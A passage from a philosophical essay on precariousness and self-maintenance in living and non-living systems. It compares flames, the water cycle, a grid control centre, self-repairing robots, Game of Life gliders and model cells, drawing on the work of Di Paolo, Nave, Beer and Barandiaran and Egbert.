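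A bacterium is more resilient than a candle flame overall, but not in every respect. The flame makes its own store of fuel, the pool of melted wax, which lasts for some minutes, far longer than syn3A's supply of ATP would. The cell, however, can do more about a shortage and can replace more of its own parts.

I think the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Resilience can increase gradually even if a particular loop, such as a catalyst that helps to make its own container, is either closed or open. Nave worries that if a flame and a cell differ only in degree, then either flames have a little purpose or nobody can say how much self-maintenance is enough for purpose. Bickhard accepts something like the first option, with his thin functions. Nave accepts neither, and so needs a condition that the flame fails outright.

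### The water cycle

Water evaporates from the sea, condenses into clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Nave, following Moreno and Mossio, lists this cycle among the systems that satisfy the enactive definition without being alive. She discusses it in only a sentence or two, and it isn't as obvious as it seems that each stage would stop without the others.

Rain would clearly stop without evaporation. The air holds enough water for about 25 millimetres of rain over the whole Earth, and on average a little under 3 millimetres falls each day, so the supply would run out in about nine days.

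Evaporation is a harder case. The oceans are about 3,700 metres deep on average and lose around 1.2 metres a year to the air, so if none of that water came back, evaporation could continue for about 3,000 years. That is a short time compared with the billions of years the water cycle has been running, so evaporation's dependence on returning water is not negligible.

A faster connection also runs through the air. Evaporation needs air that is not full of vapour, and clouds and rain remove the vapour. If they stopped, the air over the sea would become saturated, probably within weeks, and the sea would then take back as much water as it lost. Whether this connection counts depends on which version of the definition we use. Under Di Paolo's 2009 wording, the air stays as dry as it is now, so evaporation continues until the sea runs low, whereas under the later wording the air fills with vapour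 and evaporation stops.

Nave's claim therefore holds, although the loop takes either weeks or millennia to close, depending on how one reads the definition. Her further point, that the water, the sea beds and the mountains do not need the cycle to exist, is easier to establish. Geologists think that ice covered all or nearly all of the Earth around 700 million years ago, for millions of years at a stretch. The water cycle must have slowed to a small fraction of its present rate, and it sped up again when the ice melted.

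### The control centre

Nave's main example is the control centre for Britain's electricity grid, outside Reading. National Grid ran it when she was writing, and a public body, the National Energy System Operator, runs it now. The centre monitors sensors and keeps supply in line with demand. If there is too much power, it brings prices down. If demand jumps, it can tell the Dinorwig power station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir through its turbines. It also uses AI systems to forecast surges in demand and weather-related outages, so that it can act before they happen.

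The control centre runs on the electricity it regulates. If it stopped balancing the grid, supply and demand would diverge until safety equipment disconnected power stations and lines, and a blackout could follow. Without the grid, the centre's computers would run on backup generators until the fuel was gone. Each process enables the other and runs down without it, so the pair satisfies the enactive definition. Nave calls this dependence weak, but the removal test has no category for weak dependence.

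Di Paolo's adaptivity requirement does not exclude the control centre either, since the centre's purpose is roughly to detect and counter tendencies that would lead to a breakdown. Anyone who holds that precarious closure plus adaptivity gives a system its own point of view has to explain why the control centre lacks one.

Nave answers by contrasting machines with cells. The centre's silicon transistors and copper wires do not fall apart when the current stops, so a blackout only interrupts its work, which can resume as before once the power returns. In Bickhard's terms, the centre's activity is stable in the way a flame is, while its parts are stable in the way an atom is.

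Copper and silicon do wear out eventually, and then people replace them. One could draw the boundary more widely, around the grid, its engineers and the factories that make its spare parts, all of which need electricity. That larger network rebuilds its own components over decades, and looks more like an organism than the control centre does. Nave does not discuss this version. To address it, she would have to say whether an industrial economy has purposes of its own, or whether rebuilding over decades, through the decisions of people who already have purposes, is too different from what a cell does.

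She has a simpler example that doesn't raise such questions. A robot plays swingball, a game in which a ball on a string circles a pole. The robot hits the ball each time it comes past. If the hits stop, the ball slows down and hangs from its string, and then nothing triggers the robot's arm. If the robot can adjust its stroke to the wind, the system even has a form of adaptivity. Yet neither the hitting nor the ball's motion helps to secure the robot's power, which comes through a cable, and both the robot and the ball could be stored for years without harm.

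The second point is the better objection to the enactive definition. Many organisms do little to secure their energy. A parasite inside its host may be surrounded by food, as syn3A is in its laboratory broth.

### The digger that re-cuts its own channel

Nave imagines a system in which one of the parts does decay. An automatic digger cuts a channel down a hillside, and water flowing through the channel turns a waterwheel that powers the digger. The soil is poor, so the channel keeps collapsing and the digger has to keep re-cutting it.

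The channel is a constraint on the water, as an enzyme is on a reaction. It decays by itself and the system's activity rebuilds it, so its existence depends on that activity, unlike the control centre's. Many rivers do something similar without machinery by scouring out silt that would otherwise fill their beds.

But only the channel is like this. The digger and the wheel last without the channel, and nothing in the system repairs them. Closure of constraints requires every structure that directs a process within the system to depend on the others, so Nave concludes that the digger fails this requirement.

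The requirement may be too strict as she states it. Human tooth enamel is a constraint on chewing, but the body makes it once and never replaces it, so in that respect an adult's teeth are like the waterwheel. One could reply that the body at least built its teeth, while the digger had no part in making the wheel. This seems right, but it changes the condition from "the network keeps rebuilding each part" to "the network produced each part". The second condition does not guarantee that anything is precarious, since teeth can outlast their owners by thousands of years.

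Nave does not consider what would follow if the digger could mend the wheel, then its own tracks, and then its motor. Under her criterion, the digger's classification would stay the same until it could mend the last part. That may be acceptable for a criterion of life, but it leaves out most of the information about how much a system depends on its own activity.

### Robots with something to lose

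Engineers could try to build the missing vulnerability into a machine. The best-known proposal came in 2019 from the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They suggested making robots from soft, sensor-filled materials that are easy to damage, and giving them the task of keeping their internal state within safe limits. They thought a machine with a body at risk might come to evaluate events by their effect on that body, which could be the beginning of something like feeling. They did not build such a robot, and engineering work since then has mostly been about repair and growth.

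*VSL-Skin (2026)* describes a robot skin divided into small cells containing a metal with a low melting point, so heating softens a cell and cooling stiffens it. An overload can crack the metal, but the paper reports that melting and refreezing it once restores the cell's full function. In another test, the team deliberately broke four cells, trimmed them off, glued the skin around a standard robot arm and found that it worked normally. The skin is fragile, like the wine glass, because an overload can break it but it would last indefinitely if left idle. Unlike the glass, the metal can mend its own cracks if someone supplies the heat.

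To repair itself by exchanging parts, a machine must identify its own shape and move parts around. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery (2025)* presents electronic bricks that collectively identify the shape they form. They have no motors, however, and the paper leaves active self-repair to future versions. These bricks meet none of the conditions at issue here.

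Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, came closest to building a machine that replaces its own parts. Their robots are made of Truss Links, 280-gram bars that have a magnet at each end and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single bar can only crawl back and forth, but six can form a tetrahedron that moves by toppling over. Adding a seventh bar as a walking stick made the tetrahedron about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope.

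A link whose battery falls below a set level contracts, withdraws its magnets and drops off. The team compares this to programmed cell death in animals. In one experiment, a seven-link robot toppled twice to get into position and picked up a fresh link after 192 seconds. The shutdown routine then started in its old walking stick, which fell away and rolled down the slope. The robot was walking with the replacement after 379 seconds.

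A person at a keyboard controlled the robots in all the physical experiments. In the main growth experiment, the operator and the team needed 37 attempts to fold six links into a tetrahedron, adjusting the surroundings as they went. They also ran 2,000 simulations in which links moved at random for 20 minutes. A flat six-link shape formed in 44.3% of them, but a tetrahedron never did. In a separate test, robots fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart at the magnets. Each of three shapes reassembled at least once, though several attempts failed, some because links had rolled away.

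Such a robot is more precarious than the control centre in one respect. When its batteries run down, the links let go and the body comes apart. Each link carries its own charged battery, so a robot that picks up a new link gains energy as well as a part. With enough charged links lying around, it could in principle close the loop by using its energy to find the links that supply that energy. Wyder and colleagues showed only a single replacement, with a human making the decisions.

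In another respect the robot is like the grid, because its links separate but each one stays intact and would work again after a recharge. The links let go only because the designers wrote a rule for it, since their permanent magnets would otherwise hold without power. The robot also takes up finished links, each containing more than $200 worth of materials, whereas a bacterium assembles an enzyme from amino acids. Each link has its own motors, battery and controller, so it is closer to a donated organ than to an amino acid, which is what the team compares it to.

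Growth can also happen without self-maintenance. In *Robotic Budding (2026)*, an operator steers a modular robot so that it docks with spare modules one after another, then releases them as a second robot with the same structure. The parent keeps all its original modules, including any that are worn out, and the offspring consists entirely of new ones. By contrast, syn3A replaces its parts continually, and when it divides, both daughters receive old and new molecules.

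The table compares all these systems on three conditions. The first is the enactive definition, and the other two come from Nave's objection to it. Decay here means falling apart soon after the activity stops, since everything falls apart eventually.

| System | Closed, precarious network | Parts decay without the activity | Network rebuilds its parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal cell (syn3A) | Yes | Many do; DNA hardly at all | Yes |
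| Candle flame | Yes | Vapour and hot gas do; wick and wax do not | Vapour, hot gas and wax cup only |
| Convection cells | Doubtful, since they re-form unaided | The flow does; liquid and container do not | The flow only |
| Hurricane | Yes | Yes | Winds and clouds, but not the warm sea |
| Water cycle | Yes, over weeks or millennia | Some river channels do | Some river channels |
| Grid control centre | Yes | No | No; people replace them |
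| Robot playing swingball | Yes | No | No |
| Digger and waterwheel | Yes | The channel only | The channel only |
| Self-repairing skin | No | No | Re-melts cracked metal, given heat |
| Shape-sensing bricks | No | No | No |
| Truss Link robot | Possible in principle, with charged links to hand | Its shape does, by a programmed rule; its links do not | Swaps in finished links, under human control |
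| Budding robot | No | No | No; it assembles a copy |

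## A glider in the Game of Life

The verdicts on the control centre and the water cycle depended heavily on which processes an observer chose to list, and nobody could list them all. The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a world simple enough for a complete list. It is a cellular automaton like Bittorio, but it runs on an unlimited flat grid. Each square is either on or off, and all the squares update together. A square's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

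- An off square turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.
- An on square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

A lone on square therefore vanishes at the next step. Four on squares in a two-by-two block stay on for ever, because each has three on neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five on squares that moves. In the diagram, # is an on square and each frame shows the same part of the grid:

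```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At every step two squares turn on, two turn off and three stay on. After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one square further down and one further to the right. Nothing in the Game of Life can spread faster than one square per step. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, a paper on levels of description in physics, gives the glider's speed as *c*/4, where *c* is that limit, by analogy with the speed of light.

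No square in a glider stays on for more than four steps in a row. The glider thus resembles Jonas's organism, whose matter changes while its form persists. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used the glider since 2004 as a toy model of a living individual.

### Every update as a process

Beer treats Conway's rules as the physics of the grid and calls each local update a process. The reactants are a square and its eight neighbours, and the product is the square's next state. A process can turn a square on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off.

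Beer also gives the glider a boundary. He counts every off square that touches one of the five on squares as part of the glider, so that nothing outside can affect the on squares without first affecting the boundary. With its boundary, a glider covers 22 squares. Between steps 0 and 1 in the diagram, two of these turn on, two turn off, three stay on and fifteen stay off.

In Beer's scheme, one process enables another if its product is among the other's reactants at the next step. For a glider alone on an empty grid, these links form a closed network. A glider among other patterns is harder to describe because what happens to its boundary squares depends partly on squares outside it. Beer handles this with partial processes, which leave the outside squares unspecified. An off square in the boundary might stay off or turn on, depending on what is next to it.

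Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) first published this general network in full, with its 352 processes and 5,912 links, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. A glider has two basic shapes, each of which can point in four directions and has a mirror image. That makes 16 forms, and each covers 22 squares, which gives the 352 processes. Of these, 32 have links coming in but none going out. They produce squares that the glider leaves behind as it moves, so they are outside the closed part of the network, like the heat leaking from the toy cell.

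Beer's links look weaker than the enabling relations in the enactive definition. If an on square with three on neighbours loses one of them, it stays on, so the lost neighbour made no difference to the outcome. Di Paolo and Thompson would probably call its effect contextual. Beer gets a stricter dependence by identifying a process with its exact reactants, so any change in the neighbourhood replaces the process with a different one, even if the product is the same. Given a definition of a process, the closure of the glider's network is a fact about the grid, but this result depends heavily on the definition chosen.

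### What can fail in a glider

Beer and Di Paolo use the glider to illustrate all three of their kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

Systemic fragility concerns the individual as a whole. For Beer and colleagues, a system is precarious in this sense only if it emerges from an underlying substrate into which it can decay. A glider clearly does. We can destroy the glider at step 0 in the diagram by turning on one extra square, two rows below the row of three and one column to the left of it. At the next step an additional square turns on beside the glider's own, and the pattern is no longer a glider. Four steps after that, it has settled into a motionless ring of seven on squares, while the grid and its rules carry on as before.

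Judging by its name, processual fragility belongs to the constituent processes, and the removal test is the obvious way to look for it. Squares in the Game of Life cannot be removed, only turned on or off, so the test requires deciding what counts as removal. The natural choice is to turn off the rest of the glider. Any on square left by itself then turns off at the next step, so the processes that keep squares on pass the test immediately.

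The boundary is a harder case. An off square with no on squares around it stays off, so if the process is "this square stays off", it continues without the glider. If the process is "this square stays off next to an on square", as Beer's exact reactants imply, it ends when the on square turns off. Someone defending the glider's precariousness can add that a boundary has nothing left to separate once the glider has gone. This is fair, but the same argument was used to count DNA as precarious in the minimal cell, where the molecule lasted and only its use stopped.

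In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Beer, Gaul (2025) also takes precariousness to exclude trivial networks. An empty patch of grid is one such network. Each off square is a reactant in its neighbours' updates, so the links form loops, but every square would stay off anyway.

The two-by-two block is a harder case than the empty patch because it passes the test. Each of its four squares would turn off without the others, so they keep one another on, even though the block never changes. The nearest thing to a block outside the Game of Life is a stone, but no square can simply stay on the way a stone lasts, because the rules turn it off unless its neighbours support it. The Game of Life therefore cannot represent the contrast between things that merely last and things that maintain themselves. It is useful for studying how a self-maintaining pattern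 breaks up, but much less useful for deciding which patterns maintain themselves.

Thermodynamic fragility would ordinarily mean dependence on a flow of energy or matter, as in a candle flame. A glider in the standard Game of Life is not fragile in this sense, because the game has no energy or fuel, and a glider on an empty grid travels forever without taking anything in. Making it fragile would require changing the rules, for instance by giving each square a limited supply of something it consumes each time it turns on.

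### What is hardwired and what emerges

Beer and Di Paolo's general principle is that each of the three fragilities depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired, meaning fixed by its definition, and which emerge from its operation. Emergent aspects can disintegrate, but hardwired ones need no upkeep because nothing that happens in the system can remove them.

In the Game of Life, the squares, their two states, the rules and the regular time steps are all built in. The glider's five-square pattern, its boundary and its movement emerge from them. This makes the glider fragile in one way but not another. It can break up, because only the arrangement of on squares makes it a glider, but it cannot run out of what it needs to keep going, because the updating it relies on is built into the grid.

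The principle also helps with the earlier puzzle about Bittorio's update rule and a cell's laws of chemistry. On this view, both are part of the world in which the individual emerges, not part of the network. Bittorio can lose its pattern but not its ring of 80 cells, which is hardwired.

Most computer models of living cells hardwire much more. In *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) review how such models handle death and find almost no consistency. Modellers usually declare at the start that a cell exists, then add a condition under which it counts as dead. In one simulation of *E. coli* colonies exposed to antibiotics, a cell died when a hole in its wall passed a critical size. McShaffrey and colleagues call such a limit extrinsic because the modeller imposes it. An intrinsic limit follows from the breakdown of the processes that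 keep the individual going. As Gaul notes, a model with an extrinsic limit may contain nothing that can disintegrate. Its equations could keep running past the point of death if nobody stopped them.

An emergent pattern may still be safe. The glider could disintegrate, in the sense that some surroundings would destroy it, but on its empty grid it never will. The principle identifies what is at risk, but not how great the risk is.

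### Deriving the glider's limits

Working out an intrinsic limit means finding every situation in which the glider survives. Beer had already done part of this by brute force. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) sorts the possible disturbances from a glider's surroundings into destructive and nondestructive ones. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that the same answer follows from the process network alone, in three stages:

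1. They recovered the glider's shape from the links. Each process involves nine squares in a fixed arrangement, so the processes fit together like jigsaw pieces. An algorithm merged overlapping pieces until no more would fit, and ended with 16 arrangements, one for each form of the glider.
2. They replaced each arrangement with the matching glider and merged the links between any two gliders into a single arrow. The resulting graph contains every change of form that a glider can survive. The arrows fall into six classes, according to the kind of disturbance that causes the change.
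3. They took everything missing from the graph as fatal, and so divided all possible situations into those with a surviving glider, those with a dying one and those with none.

The graph from the second stage matches the one Beer found by trying every disturbance. As far as the team knew, nobody had derived the limits of an emergent individual this way before.

A situation here consists of 78 squares. The glider takes up 22 of them, a ring of 24 squares surrounds it, and a further ring of 32 surrounds that. The outer ring matters because the glider moves. At the next step its boundary will cover some squares in the inner ring, and the states of those squares depend partly on the outer one. Since each square can be on or off, there are 2⁷⁸ situations, or about 302 sextillion. Beer and colleagues divide them as follows:

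| State of the 78 squares | Number of situations |
| --- | --- |
| No glider at the centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |
| A glider that perishes at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| A glider that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |

The last two rows make up the glider's viability region, the set of states in which it still exists. The doomed gliders form the region's boundary, and the survivors form its interior. About one situation in 2.1 million contains a central glider, and the glider survives in about one in 786 of those.

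This makes the boundary far larger than the interior, unlike in the standard picture of a limit, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby introduced. In that picture, an organism has a few essential variables, such as temperature, that must stay within certain bounds. The organism dies if one of them goes out of bounds, but it can come close to that point and recover. A glider on its boundary never recovers, because Beer and colleagues define the boundary as the situations from which the glider is about to perish. A glider also has no fixed list of essential variables, because the squares that matter to its survival change from step to step, and some of them are outside the glider.

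### What the 0.127% leaves out

The figure gives every surrounding pattern equal weight, so half the squares around a typical glider in the count are on, as they would be in random noise. But a Game of Life grid that starts at random thins out over thousands of steps until roughly 3% of its squares are on, mostly in small groups that stay still or blink.

The chance that all 56 squares around a glider are off depends heavily on the weighting. If every arrangement of those squares is equally likely, the chance is one in 72 quadrillion. If each square independently has a 3% chance of being on, it is nearly one in five.

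Suppose that at step 0 a single stray square is on in the glider's inner ring, and the rest of the grid around the glider is empty. Applying the rules to each of the 24 possible positions shows that the stray square destroys the glider in 11 of them. Nine of those 11 are along the bottom and right-hand sides, towards which the glider is moving. In the other 13, the stray square turns off at once and the glider travels on unaffected for ever.

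To find out how often gliders survive in practice, one would have to weight each situation by how often it occurs. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer studied a related question, how the density of gliders changes over time from random starting grids. He explained the changes by the rates at which gliders form, persist and break up.

The count also covers only one step, and being inside the viability region means only that the glider will exist at the next step. A glider heading for a block ten squares away is in the interior of its region and will stay there until it comes within range of the block. If nothing else on the grid is moving, its destruction may already be inevitable.

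Beer and colleagues treat a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation to any degree. They acknowledge that counting it as surviving whenever it re-formed immediately afterwards would change both the interior and the boundary of the region. The same choice arises with the block. If one of its four squares is switched off, the square comes back at the next step because exactly three of its neighbours are on. Under the strict convention, the first block has ceased to exist and another has formed in the same place, whereas under the looser one, a single block was damaged and recovered.

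The rules of the Game of Life give no reason to prefer either description. For this reason, Beer and colleagues accept that the region they derive depends partly on the observer. This weakens the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic limits but does not remove it. A modeller can set a death threshold anywhere, whereas someone studying gliders chooses what counts as the same glider, and the limits follow from that choice.

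### Beyond the glider

Gaul's thesis extends the derivation to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which whether a square turns on or stays on depends on the proportion of on squares in a wider neighbourhood. A neighbourhood with a radius of five squares contains 121 squares, including the central one. The moving patterns, called bugs, are correspondingly large. One repeats its shape every four steps, after moving two squares along one axis and one along the other.

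Gaul then replaces the grid with a continuous plane. In an automaton called RealLife, every point on the plane is on or off, and its next state depends on how much of the area around it is on. A year earlier, Beer and colleagues had written that it was unclear what a process network would be in a continuous world, where there are infinitely many processes and no separate links to count. Gaul defines such a network and gives evidence that the networks in Larger than Life approach it as the neighbourhoods grow, but he leaves a full proof for later. He also reverses the derivation, starting from an individual's organisation and working out which rules could support it.

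These worlds are still far from chemistry. Their components cannot move, and nothing diffuses. McShaffrey and colleagues suggest moving on to simulated chemicals that react and spread, or to models made of moving particles, and hope eventually to simulate a whole cell whose limits nobody had to impose. They think this is a long way off, partly because of the computing power required and partly because it is unclear how finely to divide a cell's activity into processes, or which processes are essential. Even reading genes may not be essential, since some white blood cells expel their DNA as a net to trap microbes and stay active for a while without it.

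### Can an individual detect its own limits?

Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a system to detect danger in advance, and the glider suggests that this may often be impossible. The next state of the glider's own squares depends on those squares and the ring around them. Whether it will still be a glider also depends on the outer ring, which cannot affect its present squares within one step. Two gliders in the same state, with identical inner rings, can therefore differ in whether they are about to be destroyed.

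Beer and colleagues do not conclude that adaptivity is a mistake. They cite earlier models in which a simulated organism behaves adaptively without detecting its limits, by responding to something that usually accompanies danger. A bacterium that follows a sugar gradient may be doing much the same. Following the gradient works as long as the places with more sugar are also safe.

Gaul's more radical objection is that the viability region already accounts for everything an individual can do, including corrective action. He argues that it makes no sense to say a system was heading for the boundary and then turned away, because a system that turns away was never going to reach it. People think otherwise because they tacitly split the system into a part in danger and a regulator that rescues it, and draw the boundary only for the part in danger. He concludes that an individual's only distance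 from its limits is the time it actually has left.

Gaul bases good and bad on behaviour rather than on such distances. Low sugar is bad for *E. coli* because *E. coli* avoids it. An awkward consequence is that a poison counts as good for a bacterium that swims towards it. Gaul says that it is up to an observer to call this behaviour maladaptive. For enactivists, the poison is bad for the bacterium whether or not the bacterium avoids it.

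His argument about distance is also weaker than it looks, because he considers only what will actually happen. Two gliders could each travel for ever, one across an empty grid and the other past a stray square in one of the 13 harmless positions. Their lifetimes are the same, but moving the stray square by one place could destroy the second glider.

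## A starving cell: whether precariousness comes in degrees

An *E. coli* bacterium that runs out of sugar can live for a while on its own stores and on nutrients from dead neighbours, as *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial envelope* explains. It uses these to maintain itself, and once they are gone it slowly deteriorates. Most cells in a starved laboratory culture die, but according to *Density-Dependent Recycling Promotes the Long-Term Survival of Bacterial Populations*, a small proportion stay viable for months, plausibly because they feed on the dead.

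*Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation* uses a simple formula for how fast such a population dies:

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here β is the maintenance rate, roughly the nutrients a living cell uses per day, and α is the recycling yield, roughly the nutrients the survivors get from one dead cell. If each living cell needs the nutrients from half a dead cell per day, the death rate γ is 0.5 per day, and half the population is dead after about 1.4 days. Bacteria that were growing slowly before the food ran out need less for maintenance, so they survive longer.

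Suppose a bacterium from a slow-growing culture and one from a fast-growing culture are both still alive a day after their food ran out. In each cell, every process still needs the others, so the removal test gives the same result for both. But the fast-grown cell will probably die sooner. Its situation is worse, but it is hard to say whether that makes it more precarious.

### The case for all or nothing

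Maturana and Varela would call both bacteria equally autopoietic. Di Paolo keeps this strict view, even though it created the gap he set out to fill, because he sees two problems with letting autopoiesis have degrees. Being alive would again mean scoring well on a list of features such as growth and responsiveness, the kind of definition the theory was meant to replace. Degrees would also tie an organism's ability to make sense of its surroundings too closely to the state of its metabolism. Animals respond to many things that make no direct difference to their metabolism, and a purely metabolic scale could not explain why those things matter to them.

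The removal test is strict in the same way, because a cell's ribosomes depend on the rest of the cell for energy as much on the last day of starvation as on the first.

A starving cell gives another reason to prefer a yes-or-no test. If we measured precariousness by how much longer a process lasts with its network than without it, a dying cell would count as less precarious than a healthy one. A healthy syn3A cell can keep making protein for as long as it has food, but without its metabolic network it would run out of ATP in about two seconds. If a dying cell has fuel for ten more seconds, it can make protein for ten seconds with the network and two without it. This difference is much smaller than in the healthy cell, and it falls to zero at the moment of death.

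### The case for degrees

Varela's distinction between minor and major breakdowns fits what biologists observe. McShaffrey and colleagues give an example from apoptosis, the orderly process by which animal cells destroy themselves. Biologists used to think that a cell was bound to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, became porous. Later work showed that the cell can recover if enough mitochondria survive to keep its metabolism going and replace the ones that were lost. The breakdown seems minor if only a few mitochondria are damaged and major if nearly all of them are.

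Di Paolo can accept this without saying that autopoiesis comes in degrees. He redefines a breakdown as the severity of a tendency towards the organism's limits. The severity depends on how little time the tendency leaves the organism and how much effort the organism needs to counter it. On this definition, a living cell can be in more or less trouble while remaining fully alive.

Jonas's claim is harder to handle this way because it compares different kinds of organism, rather than the same organism in better and worse condition. He held that animals' greater freedom came with greater precariousness, so a healthy animal should be more precarious than a healthy plant. Whether that is true depends on what "more precarious" means.

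### Four things to measure

The phrase could refer to at least four quantities:

- Share is the proportion of a network's processes that would stop if the rest of the network were gone.
- Speed is how quickly those processes would stop, for instance the median time they would take.
- Nearness is how close the system is now to the edge of its viability region. Time is often the best unit, because a distance measured in temperature is hard to compare with one measured in ATP.
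- Tolerance is the proportion of possible disturbances that the system would survive, with each disturbance weighted by how likely it is.

These can rank two systems in opposite orders. The numbers below describe two invented cells, each with five processes and no food coming in:

| | Cell P | Cell Q | More precarious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share: processes that would stop | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | P |
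| Speed: median time to stop | 10 seconds | 1 hour | P |
| Nearness: time left in present conditions | 20 days | 2 hours | Q |
| Tolerance: equally likely disturbances survived | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Q |

Cell P has large reserves, but other parts of its network store and deliver them, so an isolated process cannot use them. P depends more heavily on its network than Q does, but is in much less danger.

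The share of processes that would run down without the network's support is the weakest candidate for a scale of precariousness. The enactive definition requires every process to meet this condition, so cell Q's network, where only four of five do, doesn't qualify as precarious. But if those four still form a loop without the fifth, an observer could leave the fifth off the list and count the rest as a fully precarious network. The score would then rise from 80% to 100% without any change in the cell.

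Differences in speed support Jonas's claim. A person loses consciousness about ten seconds after blood stops reaching the brain, while a cut flower can last a week. The result for tolerance is unclear. Animals can die in ways that plants cannot, such as by drowning, but an animal can also walk away from a drought that kills the plants around it. An organism can therefore have more ways to die and still be less likely to die.

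Jonas thought survival was the wrong standard for judging a form of life, so he would not have minded if animals survived no better than plants. A feeling animal tries to preserve itself as a feeling animal, and it can lose part of that, such as its sight, and still live. When he called animals more precarious, he may have meant partly that they have more to lose, which none of the four measures captures.

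### A model cell with a tipping point

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, wanted a model in which a cell could fail and recover. They objected that the usual picture treats a cell as either alive or dead, and so leaves out reversible failure.

Their model cell has two ingredients. A stands for all the chemicals of its metabolism, and F stands for food. Two molecules of A can turn one of F into a third A, and the reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile, A breaks down into waste. With square brackets for concentrations, the amount of A changes at the rate

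$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

The first term is the backward reaction, the second is the production of A from food, and the third is its breakdown. Barandiaran and Egbert set *k_b* to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1.

If the food stays at 1.4, [A] has two stable values, 0 and 7.57, with a tipping point between them at about 1.76. If [A] starts above the tipping point, it settles at 7.57, and if it starts below, it falls towards 0. With less food, the tipping point rises and the living state falls from 7.57, until they meet at a food level of about 1.095. Below that level, no amount of A can sustain itself.

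Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if its surroundings stay the same. In the precarious region, it will die unless the food increases. In the terminal region, it will die because the food cannot increase far or fast enough to save it. Their "precarious" is narrower than Di Paolo's, which covers all three regions. Even a viable cell has to keep making A from A, and if all its A disappeared, no amount of food would bring it back.

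The equation also shows how urgent starvation becomes. Suppose the cell is at its healthy level of 7.57 when its food suddenly drops, and that the food can never exceed 2. Below [A] = 1.09, even that much food is too little, so this is the point of no return. Solving the equation for the time it takes to get there gives:

| Food drops from 1.4 to | Time to the point of no return |
| --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 9.8 |
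| 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 1.1 |

The time units are arbitrary. With no production and no backward reaction, A would halve every 0.69 units in all four cases. The cells are identical in what they depend on and how fast it breaks down, but one has almost nine times as long as another before rescue becomes impossible.

Barandiaran and Egbert add a second scale, which they call the normative field. For each precarious state, it gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. A simpler version lets the food jump at once. Below an [A] of about 3.65, the food has to exceed

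$$[F]_{\text{needed}} = 0.15[A] + \frac{2}{[A]}$$

At a food level of 1.0, a cell with [A] = 3 therefore needs an increase of about 0.12, whereas one whose [A] has fallen to 1.2 needs about 0.85. The field is derived from the cell's chemistry and measures how bad the cell's situation is. This is closer to what Varela wanted than a single line between life and death. But a cell can have a low value and still be very vulnerable, because the field is zero throughout the viable region, even right beside the tipping point.

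At a food level of 1.1, for example, the living state is at [A] = 4 and the tipping point is at 3.33. A cell there could live forever if undisturbed, but it would die if it lost just over a sixth of its A and the food didn't increase. A second cell is at [A] = 7.57, but its food has just dropped to 1.0, so it is starving and has 6.4 time units left. If both cells lose 70% of their A and the food then rises to 1.4 for both, the first is left with 1.2, below the tipping point of 1.76, and dies. The starving cell is left with 2.27 and recovers, even though it was nearer to death before the shock.

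Barandiaran and Egbert place death at [A] = 0, but in the model [A] never reaches zero, because the loss slows as [A] shrinks. A real cell would eventually lose its last molecule of A, since molecules come in whole numbers. The model's chemistry determines the tipping point, but giving a time of death in the model requires choosing a threshold for [A] above zero.

### Swimming towards food

Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell move. They gave it the swim-and-tumble rule that bacteria follow, and added random errors to its readings.

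Two of their simulated cells started at different distances from the richest spot. One began in the precarious region, turned the wrong way at one point, reached the viable region, left it again and then returned for good. The other headed for the food too late and entered the terminal region while moving in the right direction. Barandiaran and Egbert describe its final efforts as following the norm but failing anyway.

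Swimming can save a cell from some states in which it would die if it stayed still. In a second version of the model, the food level is 2 at its peak and falls off with distance, and the cell swims straight towards the peak. Suppose a cell at its healthy level of 7.57 starts where the food level is 1.0. If it stays there, it passes the point of no return after 6.4 time units. If it swims, it reaches food that can sustain it after about 0.7 time units, while it still has plenty of A. Barandiaran and Egbert call a state adaptive if the cell would die by staying but can survive by swimming, and futile if even swimming cannot save it. A state can move from one class to the other if the water changes or the cell swims faster, even though the cell's metabolism stays the same, so how close a cell is to death depends on both the cell and its surroundings.

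However, the cell does not respond to its own condition. It senses food but not A, and swims the same way whether it is full or starving. This works only because more food is always better in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a cell follows norms blindly, and suspect that real agency needs a closer link between what keeps the cell alive and what steers it.

### States that last and states that only delay death

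McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, divide living states in a way that includes movement from the start. They treat an organism and its surroundings as one system whose future follows from its present state. In their notation, 𝒱 is the viability region, φ_t(x) is the state that x leads to after time *t*, and 𝒢 is the set of fatal points, where the system is at the edge of the region and moving outwards. They define two sets:

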